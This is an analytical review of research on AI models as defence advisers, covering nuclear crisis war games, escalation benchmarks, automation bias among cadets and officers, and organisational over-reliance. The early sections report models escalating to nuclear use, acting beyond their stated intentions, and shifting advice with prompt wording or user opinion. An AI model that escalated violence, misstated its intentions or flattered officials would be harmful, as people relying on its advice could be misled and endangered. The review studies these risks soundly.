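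### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. Every pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, which makes 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players went through the same steps without seeing the other's current choice:

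1. They assessed the situation, the opponent and their own judgement.
2. They predicted the opponent's next move.
3. They announced what they intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 rungs. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models saw a description of each rung but not its number. Nuclear-level moves had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating one to three rungs higher than the player had chosen.

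In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the rung for limited nuclear use or a higher one. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games reaching limited nuclear use or higher | Games reaching a threat to destroy cities or higher | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

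The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the rungs above limited nuclear use on the escalation ladder are threats, so a model that went straight to threatening cities would apparently be counted in that figure.

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced when nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was unpredictable throughout and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. Without a deadline, it reached limited nuclear use in only one of its six games, and it lost all four of those against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets, and the game's accident rule caused both of its all-out wars.

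No model chose any of the eight concessions. The models returned their forces to the starting positions in 6.9 per cent of their moves, and otherwise backed down only by using less force. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

The rules encouraged much of this, so refusing to concede was partly playing to win. Territory shifted towards whichever side chose the higher rung, and a side that gained enough of it won. A player lost military forces in a nuclear war, but the rules did not count dead civilians. In some scenarios the leaders were told that backing down would drive their allies away, and in one they were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". One of the two leaders was described in his profile as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

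But the rules cannot explain why three models behaved so differently under them, or why GPT-5.2 held back for so long even though it was losing games by doing so. So Payne's results are good evidence that models differ, and that a model can be restrained in one crisis and aggressive in another. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so the effect of the deadlines is harder to isolate, as Payne acknowledges. The study is weak evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government, and newer models have since replaced all three.

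### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played leaders who had to act every turn. A minister would want an adviser to set out several options and their risks, and could reject all of them. Two later studies asked models for a recommendation, which is closer to how a defence ministry would use them.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that they were advising the only nuclear-armed country in an academic board game. The opponent could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. The leadership expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and the situation, even when its side was already winning comfortably.

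*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and seven other models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Half were about escalation in a crisis, and the models picked from a fixed list of responses. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios.

GPT-5.2 almost always recommended a launch in Touchent's game, almost never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's game. Each figure depends on what the prompt describes, what counts as winning and which options are available, so none is the model's "true" rate. A ministry would learn more by testing the model with its own instructions, data and typical questions.

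In the benchmark, models recommended nuclear threats more often than nuclear use. The share of answers recommending either ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. The share also depended on which country the models were advising, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample of written answers, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

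The 2025 benchmark found a different pattern for conventional force. When the only options were to use force or not, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The models date from 2024, but the results suggest that a ministry should not rely on tests in which the model advised another country.

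A model that is restrained in one area may not be restrained in another. In the 2026 benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. A restrained response can also break the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the approach of Rivera and colleagues to legal risk, moral harm and regional bias.

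### Agreeing with the person who asks

An adviser can also fail by accepting whatever the person asking already believes, which AI researchers call sycophancy. In the border case, a general who expects an attack might ask for three ways to hold the river when the enemy crosses. A good staff officer would first ask why the general was so sure the enemy would cross, while a sycophantic model would give three competent answers without mentioning that the field hospitals still have no blood supplies.

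A model should change its recommendation if a minister says that avoiding escalation matters more to her than deterrence, because setting goals is her job. It should not change its recommendation just because she says she feels certain of an attack, since her feeling is not evidence about the neighbour. A fair test would give a model the same facts many times, vary only the opinion that the user expresses, and count how often the recommendation changes to match. Neither Payne's study nor the two benchmarks included this test.

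The closest evidence comes from the 2026 benchmark. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. For three of the eight models, this significantly increased the share of nuclear threats and strikes, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The effect is modest, and part of it may be reasonable, since a threat to the country's survival is a new fact, although the mention of a strike is not.

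In one of Payne's scenarios, two models responded very differently to a briefing that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack and might launch within hours. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, playing the same scenario against GPT-5.2, accepted the briefing's premise and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn.

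Asking a model to play several advisers who argue with each other may not give an officer a real second opinion. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this, the simulated experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised that they had to discuss the decision. The researchers called this pattern "farcical harmony". Describing all the team members as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what the team decided. The researchers expected more capable models to produce better discussions, but that still needs to be tested.

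### Different answers to the same question

In the 2026 benchmark, each model answered every question five times, with the options in a random order. A model chose the same option all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

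Two officials could therefore type the same question into the same system and get opposite advice. Both answers would be confident and well argued, with no sign that the system might have said something else. Running the question many times would show how much the answers vary, but consistent answers aren't necessarily sound. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so their study can't show whether human experts would have been more consistent.

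Small changes to the instructions can affect a model's recommendation more than the facts of the case. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs in English and in none of those in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to write all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. It was 37 per cent when the added instruction was to write the analysis in Japanese.

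Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that the model draws on this writing when it reasons in Japanese. The English answers fit this explanation, since the model recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 that mentioned moral considerations and 11 of the 17 that did not. However, the model wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

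The setting was artificial, but the same problem could arise in practice. A contractor could add an instruction about the language of the analysis to a ministry's system, assuming that it only affects formatting, when it might also change the advice.

### Options that nobody listed

The benchmarks also show how much a recommendation depends on the list of options. In 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was no force. When Jensen and colleagues added threatening force as a third option, it mostly chose the threat. In scenarios about intervening abroad, adding a middle option made every model less likely to recommend a major intervention, and usually less likely to recommend doing nothing. An official who wants a small intervention could therefore make a model more likely to recommend it by listing it between inaction and invasion, just as staff can when they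 present options to a minister.

In the 2026 study, the researchers repeated a sample of questions and let the models answer "none of the above" and propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 28 of 72 answers on the other topics. The two experts who wrote the scenarios reviewed these proposals and found that most resembled a listed option with conditions attached or combined several options.

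The clearest case was arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not. In 14 of 24 answers, the models rejected both and recommended cooperating on certain conditions. Much of diplomacy consists of such conditions. In the border case, for example, the government might offer to postpone the next NATO exercise if the brigades leave by Friday.

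## Do officers and officials defer to a machine more than to a human adviser?

Experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice from machines, but not that officers trust a machine more than a human adviser. Researchers have hardly tested senior officials. In the most relevant military study, cadets changed their answers about as often on the advice of an AI as on that of a human analyst.

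Much of the research on automation bias includes no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have relied less on one.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that people defer to machines comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used cockpit simulations to study how people work with automated aids. They described automation as a mental shortcut that can replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot takes this shortcut if she stops reading her instruments because she expects a warning light to come on when something is wrong.

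People are more likely to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of the research found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

A more reliable system can be safer even if its users check it less. Suppose one system gives 2 wrong answers in 100, and its users, who seldom check, catch one of them. Another gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and its more wary users catch 15. The first group acts on one wrong answer and the second acts on five. But the first group's one uncaught error could be a failure to detect the surprise attack that the ministry bought the system to detect.

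### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times, with feedback, and then did ten test rounds:

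1. The participant saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. In most rounds, a message then gave an adviser's answer. It described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers randomly varied the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. The AI and the human analyst gave advice in identical words, so the experiment could test whether people prefer one to the other.

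Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They did not prefer machines in general. They switched most often when the adviser was a human described as extensively tested, but when the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may think even an unfinished algorithm is better than an analyst who is still learning.

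The AI had less influence on people who were good at the task. Those who got all five practice rounds right switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for a poorly tested one. They were somewhat more willing to follow a well-tested human analyst, switching about 24 per cent of the time, a rate that was the same however well people had done in practice.

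Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index switched to the AI's answer about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

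The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because switching is not necessarily a mistake. Half of the advice was right, and participants had averaged only 53 per cent in untimed practice, where guessing would have earned 50. Someone who can barely do the task has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training. Participants received feedback only in practice, so they couldn't find out that even the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong half the time. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

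A better measure of over-reliance is whether switching improved the answer. Horowitz and Kahn report this for people who had done badly during practice. Among those who knew least about AI, about half of the switches made on AI advice turned a wrong answer into a right one and the rest did the reverse, while among those who knew most, nearly 70 per cent of switches were improvements. This supports the idea that people who know more about AI are better at telling its good advice from its bad, at least when the evidence is a picture.

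### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a key feature of the aircraft was completely hidden and nobody could check the advice.

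| Easy rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated error rate when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The table gives two error rates for each group because the researchers divided by different totals. The lower rates, 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets, are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The higher rates, 18.2 and 8.3 per cent, are shares of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups such as age, sex and practice scores. A ministry should use the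 higher rates to judge how often people follow wrong advice.

The reported switching rates understate how often wrong advice changed a correct answer. Some participants had already given the wrong answer when the AI agreed with them, and the researchers did not count that as a switch. In the practice rounds, the public were right 52 per cent of the time and the cadets 77 per cent. If each group did as well in the easy test rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time and the cadets about 10 per cent. These rough estimates suggest a larger advantage for the cadets than the reported rates do.

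Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was similar in both groups, at 45.1 and 44.4 per cent, and much more common than automation bias. But they counted aversion whenever someone kept their first answer after correct advice, which must include many people who already agreed with the AI. The cadets had about 258 easy rounds with correct AI advice. If their first answer was right in 77 per cent of these, they needed correcting in only about 60, yet the study counted 229 cases of aversion. In most of those cases, the cadets probably kept their answer because the AI had just confirmed it.

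The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The 44 to 45 per cent figure also does not show what share of good advice people rejected. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the cadets were too sceptical of AI as well as less gullible.

### Did the cadets prefer the machine?

The error rates above cover only advice from the AI. To compare the two advisers, Kahn and colleagues measured how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice. Members of the public switched in 12.1 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 per cent with human advice. Neither difference was statistically significant.

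The description of the adviser affected the cadets much more than the matched public sample. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. For the public sample, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

These figures are about half the switching rates in the paper's summary tables, which give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. The comparisons between advisers are therefore safer to use than the rates themselves, but they do not rule out a modest preference. The cadets made only about 1,040 decisions with each kind of adviser, so the results are consistent with a true gap of about two percentage points in either direction, which is sizeable when people switch only 6 per cent of the time.

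The cadets' opinions don't suggest that they prefer machines. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, more agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. But the cadets were also more enthusiastic than the public about AI's potential benefits.

It is sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested when deciding how much to trust it, provided the description of the testing is true. In this experiment, the description was uninformative, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one. The cadets relied on a description they could not check. In a real ministry, that description might come from the company selling the software, and an officer who relied on it could be misled if it were inaccurate.

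It is also unclear why the cadets made fewer errors. They were better at recognising the aircraft and knew more about AI, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would make an error. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the small amount of course credit offered may have attracted the more diligent ones.

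Defense One's headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes too far, because the study compared two groups of people and did not train either. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### What senior officers say

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rather than cadets, who have not yet commanded anyone. The United States chooses its generals and admirals from among the officers at these colleges. Most of those surveyed were between 36 and 55 years old.

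Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary product at once to estimate how much each one matters. The officers read that the US Army had adopted a new AI technology in a large war against a powerful opponent. They rated their trust in nine versions of it that differed in features such as purpose, precision, human control, casualties and regulation. He converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

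The officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the system and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when the technology caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Adoption of the technology by China, Russia or an American ally made no clear difference.

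Lushenko argues that these results contradict the idea that military people defer to machines uncritically. They are good evidence that senior officers say they would distinguish between systems. But he didn't observe anyone taking or rejecting advice, and his survey had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether officers would trust an AI more or less than a colleague.

The technology in Lushenko's scenarios also resembles a weapon more than an adviser. Officers read about platforms on the ground, in the air or in space, and about how many people died when the army used them. Lushenko thinks attitudes to such systems probably carry over to AI that helps leaders decide on strategy, but he did not test this. He notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

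Officers' stated trust in AI may not predict how they act. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That could be healthy caution about today's systems, but it would be algorithm aversion if it applied to a system that outperformed every alternative. Officers may also use systems they distrust. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that they can approve AI technologies without trusting them. Officers who are ordered to use the software could behave as if they trusted it, and a survey of attitudes would not detect this.

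### When players and software disagree

War games show more directly what people do with a recommendation. The clearest example in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) is a planning game at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. Organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the very beginning because of problems in earlier exercises, but the players asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

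The plan looked plausible but did not allow for limited resources. The players noticed this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost because it was slow to change course.

The player's remark is an example of automation bias, because he or she appealed to the machine after the team had found the mistake. However, it was one person in one game, and the rest of the team had recognised the problem. Part of the delay may also have come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A flawed first draft from a respected colonel might have had the same effect. Testing this would have required giving another team the same plan under a colonel's name.

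In an exercise earlier that month, students on a basic course for Army strategists did not follow the machine. They had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final policy was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. They had their own view and were willing to keep it. This too was a single exercise, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

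The students in the exercise also did not consider how the crisis might affect Taiwan, and the scenario, their papers and Donovan's output did not mention it. If people and software overlook the same thing, no disagreement between them will alert the officer, whichever of them the officer trusts more.

Larger crisis games have usually had people and machines play separately. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human security council and an AI one played the same crisis over Taiwan, and people playing China responded to each council separately. Lamparth and colleagues likewise compared teams of human experts with model-simulated teams. Such games can show whether a machine would choose differently from people, but not whether people would give up their own choice after hearing the machine's.

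The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop, with a prototype simulation, on how human and machine biases affect each other in nuclear crises. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, imagined an AI adviser with a seat at the US National Security Council. Discussions like these can suggest what to test, but they don't measure how often officials defer to a machine.

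Survey experiments come closer to testing real officials. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) proposed that national security practitioners may see an algorithm's judgements differently from a person's. Lin-Greenberg presented survey experiments with American practitioners in the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, and reported that AI use by their own side or a rival significantly affected their decisions in imaginary international crises.

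This is useful evidence that practitioners care whether AI is involved, but AI can affect a decision without the official deferring to it. In the border case, an official who learns that software produced the warning might mobilise sooner because she trusts it, or ask for another satellite pass because she doesn't.

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, in which senior officials receive conflicting recommendations from a machine and a human adviser with a similar record. Without it, any claim about whether ministers would side with the machine or their staff is a guess.

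### How mistakes change trust

In most of these experiments, people receive advice for a few minutes, whereas ministers work with advisers for months or years and see some of them make mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how trust changes when an AI catches a human adviser's mistake. They asked 157 people to plan a course schedule with an academic adviser. In some versions, the adviser approved a course that the student could not take. The AI sometimes caught the mistake, either automatically or because the adviser had asked it to check. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

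People had less trust in an adviser who had made a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. But they did not trust the AI more for correcting the mistake. Trust also did not differ significantly between cases where the AI checked automatically, the adviser asked it to check, or there was no AI.

Students planning their courses are in a very different position from a minister reading intelligence, but neither can easily check the answer. If the result carried over, a minister who saw software correct her analyst would trust the analyst less and the software no more than before. She might then favour the software only because her opinion of the analyst had fallen. Kim and colleagues did not test which adviser people would choose in that situation.

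People may also blame the wrong adviser. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 video-game players command a simulated naval force. One AI advised how many of their five aircraft to send on the attack, and another advised how many to keep for defence. The players had thirty seconds for each decision and saw the final result only after several decisions.

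Players changed their approach more after a bad result than after a good one. But they often failed to identify which decision had caused the failure, and blamed one AI for problems that had little to do with its advice. The study had few participants and no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people favour machines. It does show how hard it is to learn whom to trust when results come late and depend on several choices. In the border case, a government that moved troops on the software's forecast and its ambassador's advice might never find out which one was wrong.

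### From aircraft pictures to ministers

The evidence doesn't support the claim that officers generally trust machines more than human advisers. The cadets treated the two about equally in one quick task. In the public survey, respondents' preference depended on how much testing and training each adviser was said to have had. There is no direct evidence about ministers.

Horowitz and Kahn tested the general public partly because fairly junior personnel, "rather than elites working in the White House", would identify aircraft. Their results are most relevant to someone like the duty analyst in the border case, who has to decide quickly whether a shape at the railhead is a tank or a recovery vehicle. She can compare the software's label with the picture, as the participants could in the easier rounds.

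The minister has to judge whether the neighbour's president intends to attack, which she cannot see in a picture. That could make her depend more on every adviser, human or machine. But she has days instead of seconds and can ask for a second opinion, which could make her depend less on any one of them. A seven-second test cannot show which of these differences matters more.

In the aircraft experiments, the human adviser and the AI each appeared only as a line of text. Participants could not ask the human analyst for reasons, and they knew nothing about the analyst's past work beyond a description of testing and training. A minister may have known her chief of defence intelligence for years, and may trust him more for his experience or less because she thinks he exaggerates threats. A current language model could defend its answer in several fluent paragraphs and reply to objections, which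 might make it more persuasive than a label reading "enemy".

It is also hard to say where ministers would fall on Horowitz and Kahn's curve. Some may know just enough about AI to be overconfident in it, while others may avoid it altogether. Measuring this may not help a ministry much, because the bottom of the curve and its peak were only five percentage points apart, in a task that ministers never do.

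Finally, the participants decided alone and lost almost nothing if they were wrong. A minister has to defend her decision to colleagues, parliament and the public. She may follow the software because she fears having to explain why she ignored it, even if she trusts her ambassador more. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues write that standard procedures in armed forces could direct staff to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest that experiments with teams could test this.

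## How can an organisation come to rely on a model more than on its advisers?

An organisation can come to rely on a model even if nobody in it trusts the model more than they trust a colleague. In the border case, the duty analyst may doubt the software's warning but still pass it to her superiors because she has only ten minutes, because the ministry punished her predecessor for ignoring one, or because the colleague she would have asked has left. An experiment that tests one person at one screen cannot detect these pressures.

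Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, led a research project on how AI might affect decisions to go to war. Her paper *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* summarises the work of the project's 22 researchers, who came from fields including law, engineering and philosophy. Apart from Lushenko's survey of officers, most of the work consists of arguments and thought experiments. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that deference to machines can become part of an organisation's procedures. It would then continue after everyone who first deferred had moved to another job.

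### Deadlines that leave no room to check

Erskine and Davis worry about procedures that leave staff less time to check a model's predictions. They may start to see the checks as redundant, and the ministry may eventually drop them.

Suppose a warning cell receives 60 model assessments a day, and an analyst needs 40 minutes to check one against its sources. Three analysts working eight hours each can check 36, so 24 go forward unchecked. If the head of the cell orders them to check all 60, they have 24 minutes for each. The cell will then record every assessment as checked, although the analysts have only 60 per cent of the time they need.

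Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that people are especially likely to over-trust machine output under time pressure. It discusses Svod, a Russian system meant to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. But Russia adopted such systems partly because its officers had failed to make timely decisions without them.

A ministry with days to decide could use the time that software saves to check the software's output. But checking can also take too long. Osonde Osoba, one of the project's researchers, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient oversight slows decisions so much that the government becomes less able to deter an attack. His colleague Neil Renic suggests using virtual-reality exercises to vary the pace and see when decisions get worse, which would give a ministry some basis for setting its deadlines.

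### Who gets the blame

An officer may pass on a warning that she thinks is probably false if overriding it is riskier for her career. Suppose she puts the chance that it is false at 70 per cent. If she overrides it and an attack comes, she loses her job, which she rates as a harm of 10. If she passes it on and nothing happens, she gets a mild rebuke, which she rates as a harm of 1. Her expected harm is 3 (0.3 × 10) if she overrides the warning and 0.7 (0.7 × 1) if she passes it on. She would override it only if she were more than about 91 per cent sure that it was false.

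This calculation would be the same if the warning came from a senior analyst and overriding him carried the same penalty. An officer has more reason to defer to the model only if the ministry is harsher on people who override software. That could happen if the system logs every warning she dismisses, while her conversations with colleagues leave no record.

Erskine is concerned about a different kind of blame, which she calls misplaced responsibility. Leaders may feel less responsible for a war if they think the machine made the judgement. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, “war”* that this is more likely when a system seems human, because people may then imagine that it can bear responsibility. A minister might therefore follow a model to ease her conscience, even if parliament would blame her just as much.

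Blame could also make people less willing to follow machines. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, another project member, thinks adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine error. If voters react the same way, officials would struggle to defend a mistake by saying that a system recommended it. None of this work measures how defence ministries assign blame. A ministry could use its own records to compare what happened to people who wrongly overrode a system with what happened to those who wrongly followed one.

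### Staff cuts

Software that does the work of a large staff gives a ministry a reason to employ fewer people. The US National Defense University (NDU) has published the claim that tools such as ChatGPT take seconds to produce insights that "once required entire teams of analysts". The comparison of 20 people using Maven with a cell of 2,000 in Iraq is a similar argument for cutting staff.

A ministry that cuts posts according to how much routine work they involve risks losing people who would challenge the model. In the border case, one analyst has followed the neighbour's army for years but spends most of his week compiling tables. Software can compile the tables, so his post looks unnecessary. But he is also the person who would have pointed out that these brigades hold an exercise every autumn. After he leaves, the model's forecast may reach the minister without objection, and she may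 take this to mean that everyone agrees.

Davis argues that decisions about force need "experts in the loop", people who know the subject and have the authority to influence the decision. In her view, technicians who mainly understand the software are inadequate for this role.

However, a large staff does not necessarily produce more dissent, since many of its members may just pass on the same view. A large headquarters can also be dangerous in war. Ares & Athena's *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?*, from a British Army research centre, asks why headquarters have become so big and whether they could survive on a battlefield where the enemy can see them. The number of posts a ministry cuts may therefore matter less than whether it keeps the people who know enough to disagree.

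### Three advisers who consult the same model

Suppose a minister asks her intelligence chief, her military planner and her ambassador whether a neighbouring country will attack. Each of them privately consults the same model, which wrongly predicts an attack. The intelligence chief writes a paper emphasising the tanks, the planner emphasises the fuel, and the ambassador emphasises the coming election, but all three predict an attack. The minister thinks she has three independent opinions, when all of them came from the model.

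Suppose that each adviser working alone would get 20 per cent of such questions wrong, as would the model, and that the advisers' errors are independent.

| How the advisers reach their answers | How often all three agree | How often they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 52% | 1.5% |
| All repeat the model's answer | 100% | 20% |
| All start from the model's answer, and each catches a quarter of its mistakes | 89% | 9.5% |

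The last row assumes that each adviser catches mistakes independently and never rejects a correct answer. Even so, when the advisers agree, they are about six times as likely to be wrong as advisers who work alone. Advisers who repeat the model also never disagree, whereas independent advisers would disagree on 48 per cent of these questions, and the minister could see from this that the answer was uncertain.

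Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem algorithmic monoculture. They argue that using similar systems reduces the variety of thinking that helps people recognise deception and surprise. If all three advisers used the same model, the neighbour could mislead them all by fooling it.

*Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that headquarters across NATO's Allied Command Operations have used Maven in exercises. That creates the conditions for monoculture, though it doesn't prove that officers there think more alike. NATO's version can also run several companies' models. Even one model's answers vary, so the three advisers could disagree by chance, and the minister might mistake this for a real difference of opinion.

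Erskine and Miller point out that a large government may use more than one AI system. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which see each other as rivals, and each could build its own system. A president might then receive conflicting AI assessments. This would be better than false agreement, provided that the systems didn't share the same underlying model or data. But a president with an hour to decide might struggle to work out why the assessments differed. If officials merged them into one recommendation first, the president might never learn of the disagreement.

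### Losing the skills to disagree

Junior officers and analysts learn partly by doing work that software can now do. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) begins with an AI system that developed courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, argues that losing the "productive struggle" through which people learn to think critically is a greater danger than technical failure.

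Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* applies this argument to military doctrine. Doctrine requires interpretation, so an officer who bases a decision on it has to reconstruct the situation and form her own view. She can get a yes or no from a language model without doing either.

A ministry that gives its junior analysts' work to software might not notice for years that it is no longer training replacements for its senior analysts. Suppose an analyst needs ten years of that work to learn how a neighbouring country's army behaves. The current senior analysts would keep catching the software's mistakes until they retired. Until then, the ministry would have a good safety record, which it might use as evidence that it no longer needed to train juniors.

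Brittain-Hale and Soldaat develop this argument furthest, drawing on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. Clausewitz thought that a commander needed *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation. It involves some talent, but it develops through education, experience and practice at making judgements. Commanders who routinely accept a model's answers get less of this practice. They then become worse at noticing when the model is wrong, which gives them more reason to accept its next answer.

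Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn that a system's design can contain political choices that its users don't see. The weights in the ranking example are one such choice.

The first step of the argument, that people lose skills they stop using, is plausible, but these articles do not measure how much skill officers lose by using AI. There is some evidence for the later step, that less skilled people defer more. In the nine-country aircraft experiment, the AI had less influence on people who were good at the task. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice far less often, so that rate does not apply everywhere.

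Osoba replies that specialising involves losing some skills. Officers who no longer have to calculate train schedules can become better at other things, and the team may perform better as a result. The ministry therefore needs to decide which skills it must keep. These probably include judging the intentions of the neighbour's president, but not adding up railway wagons.

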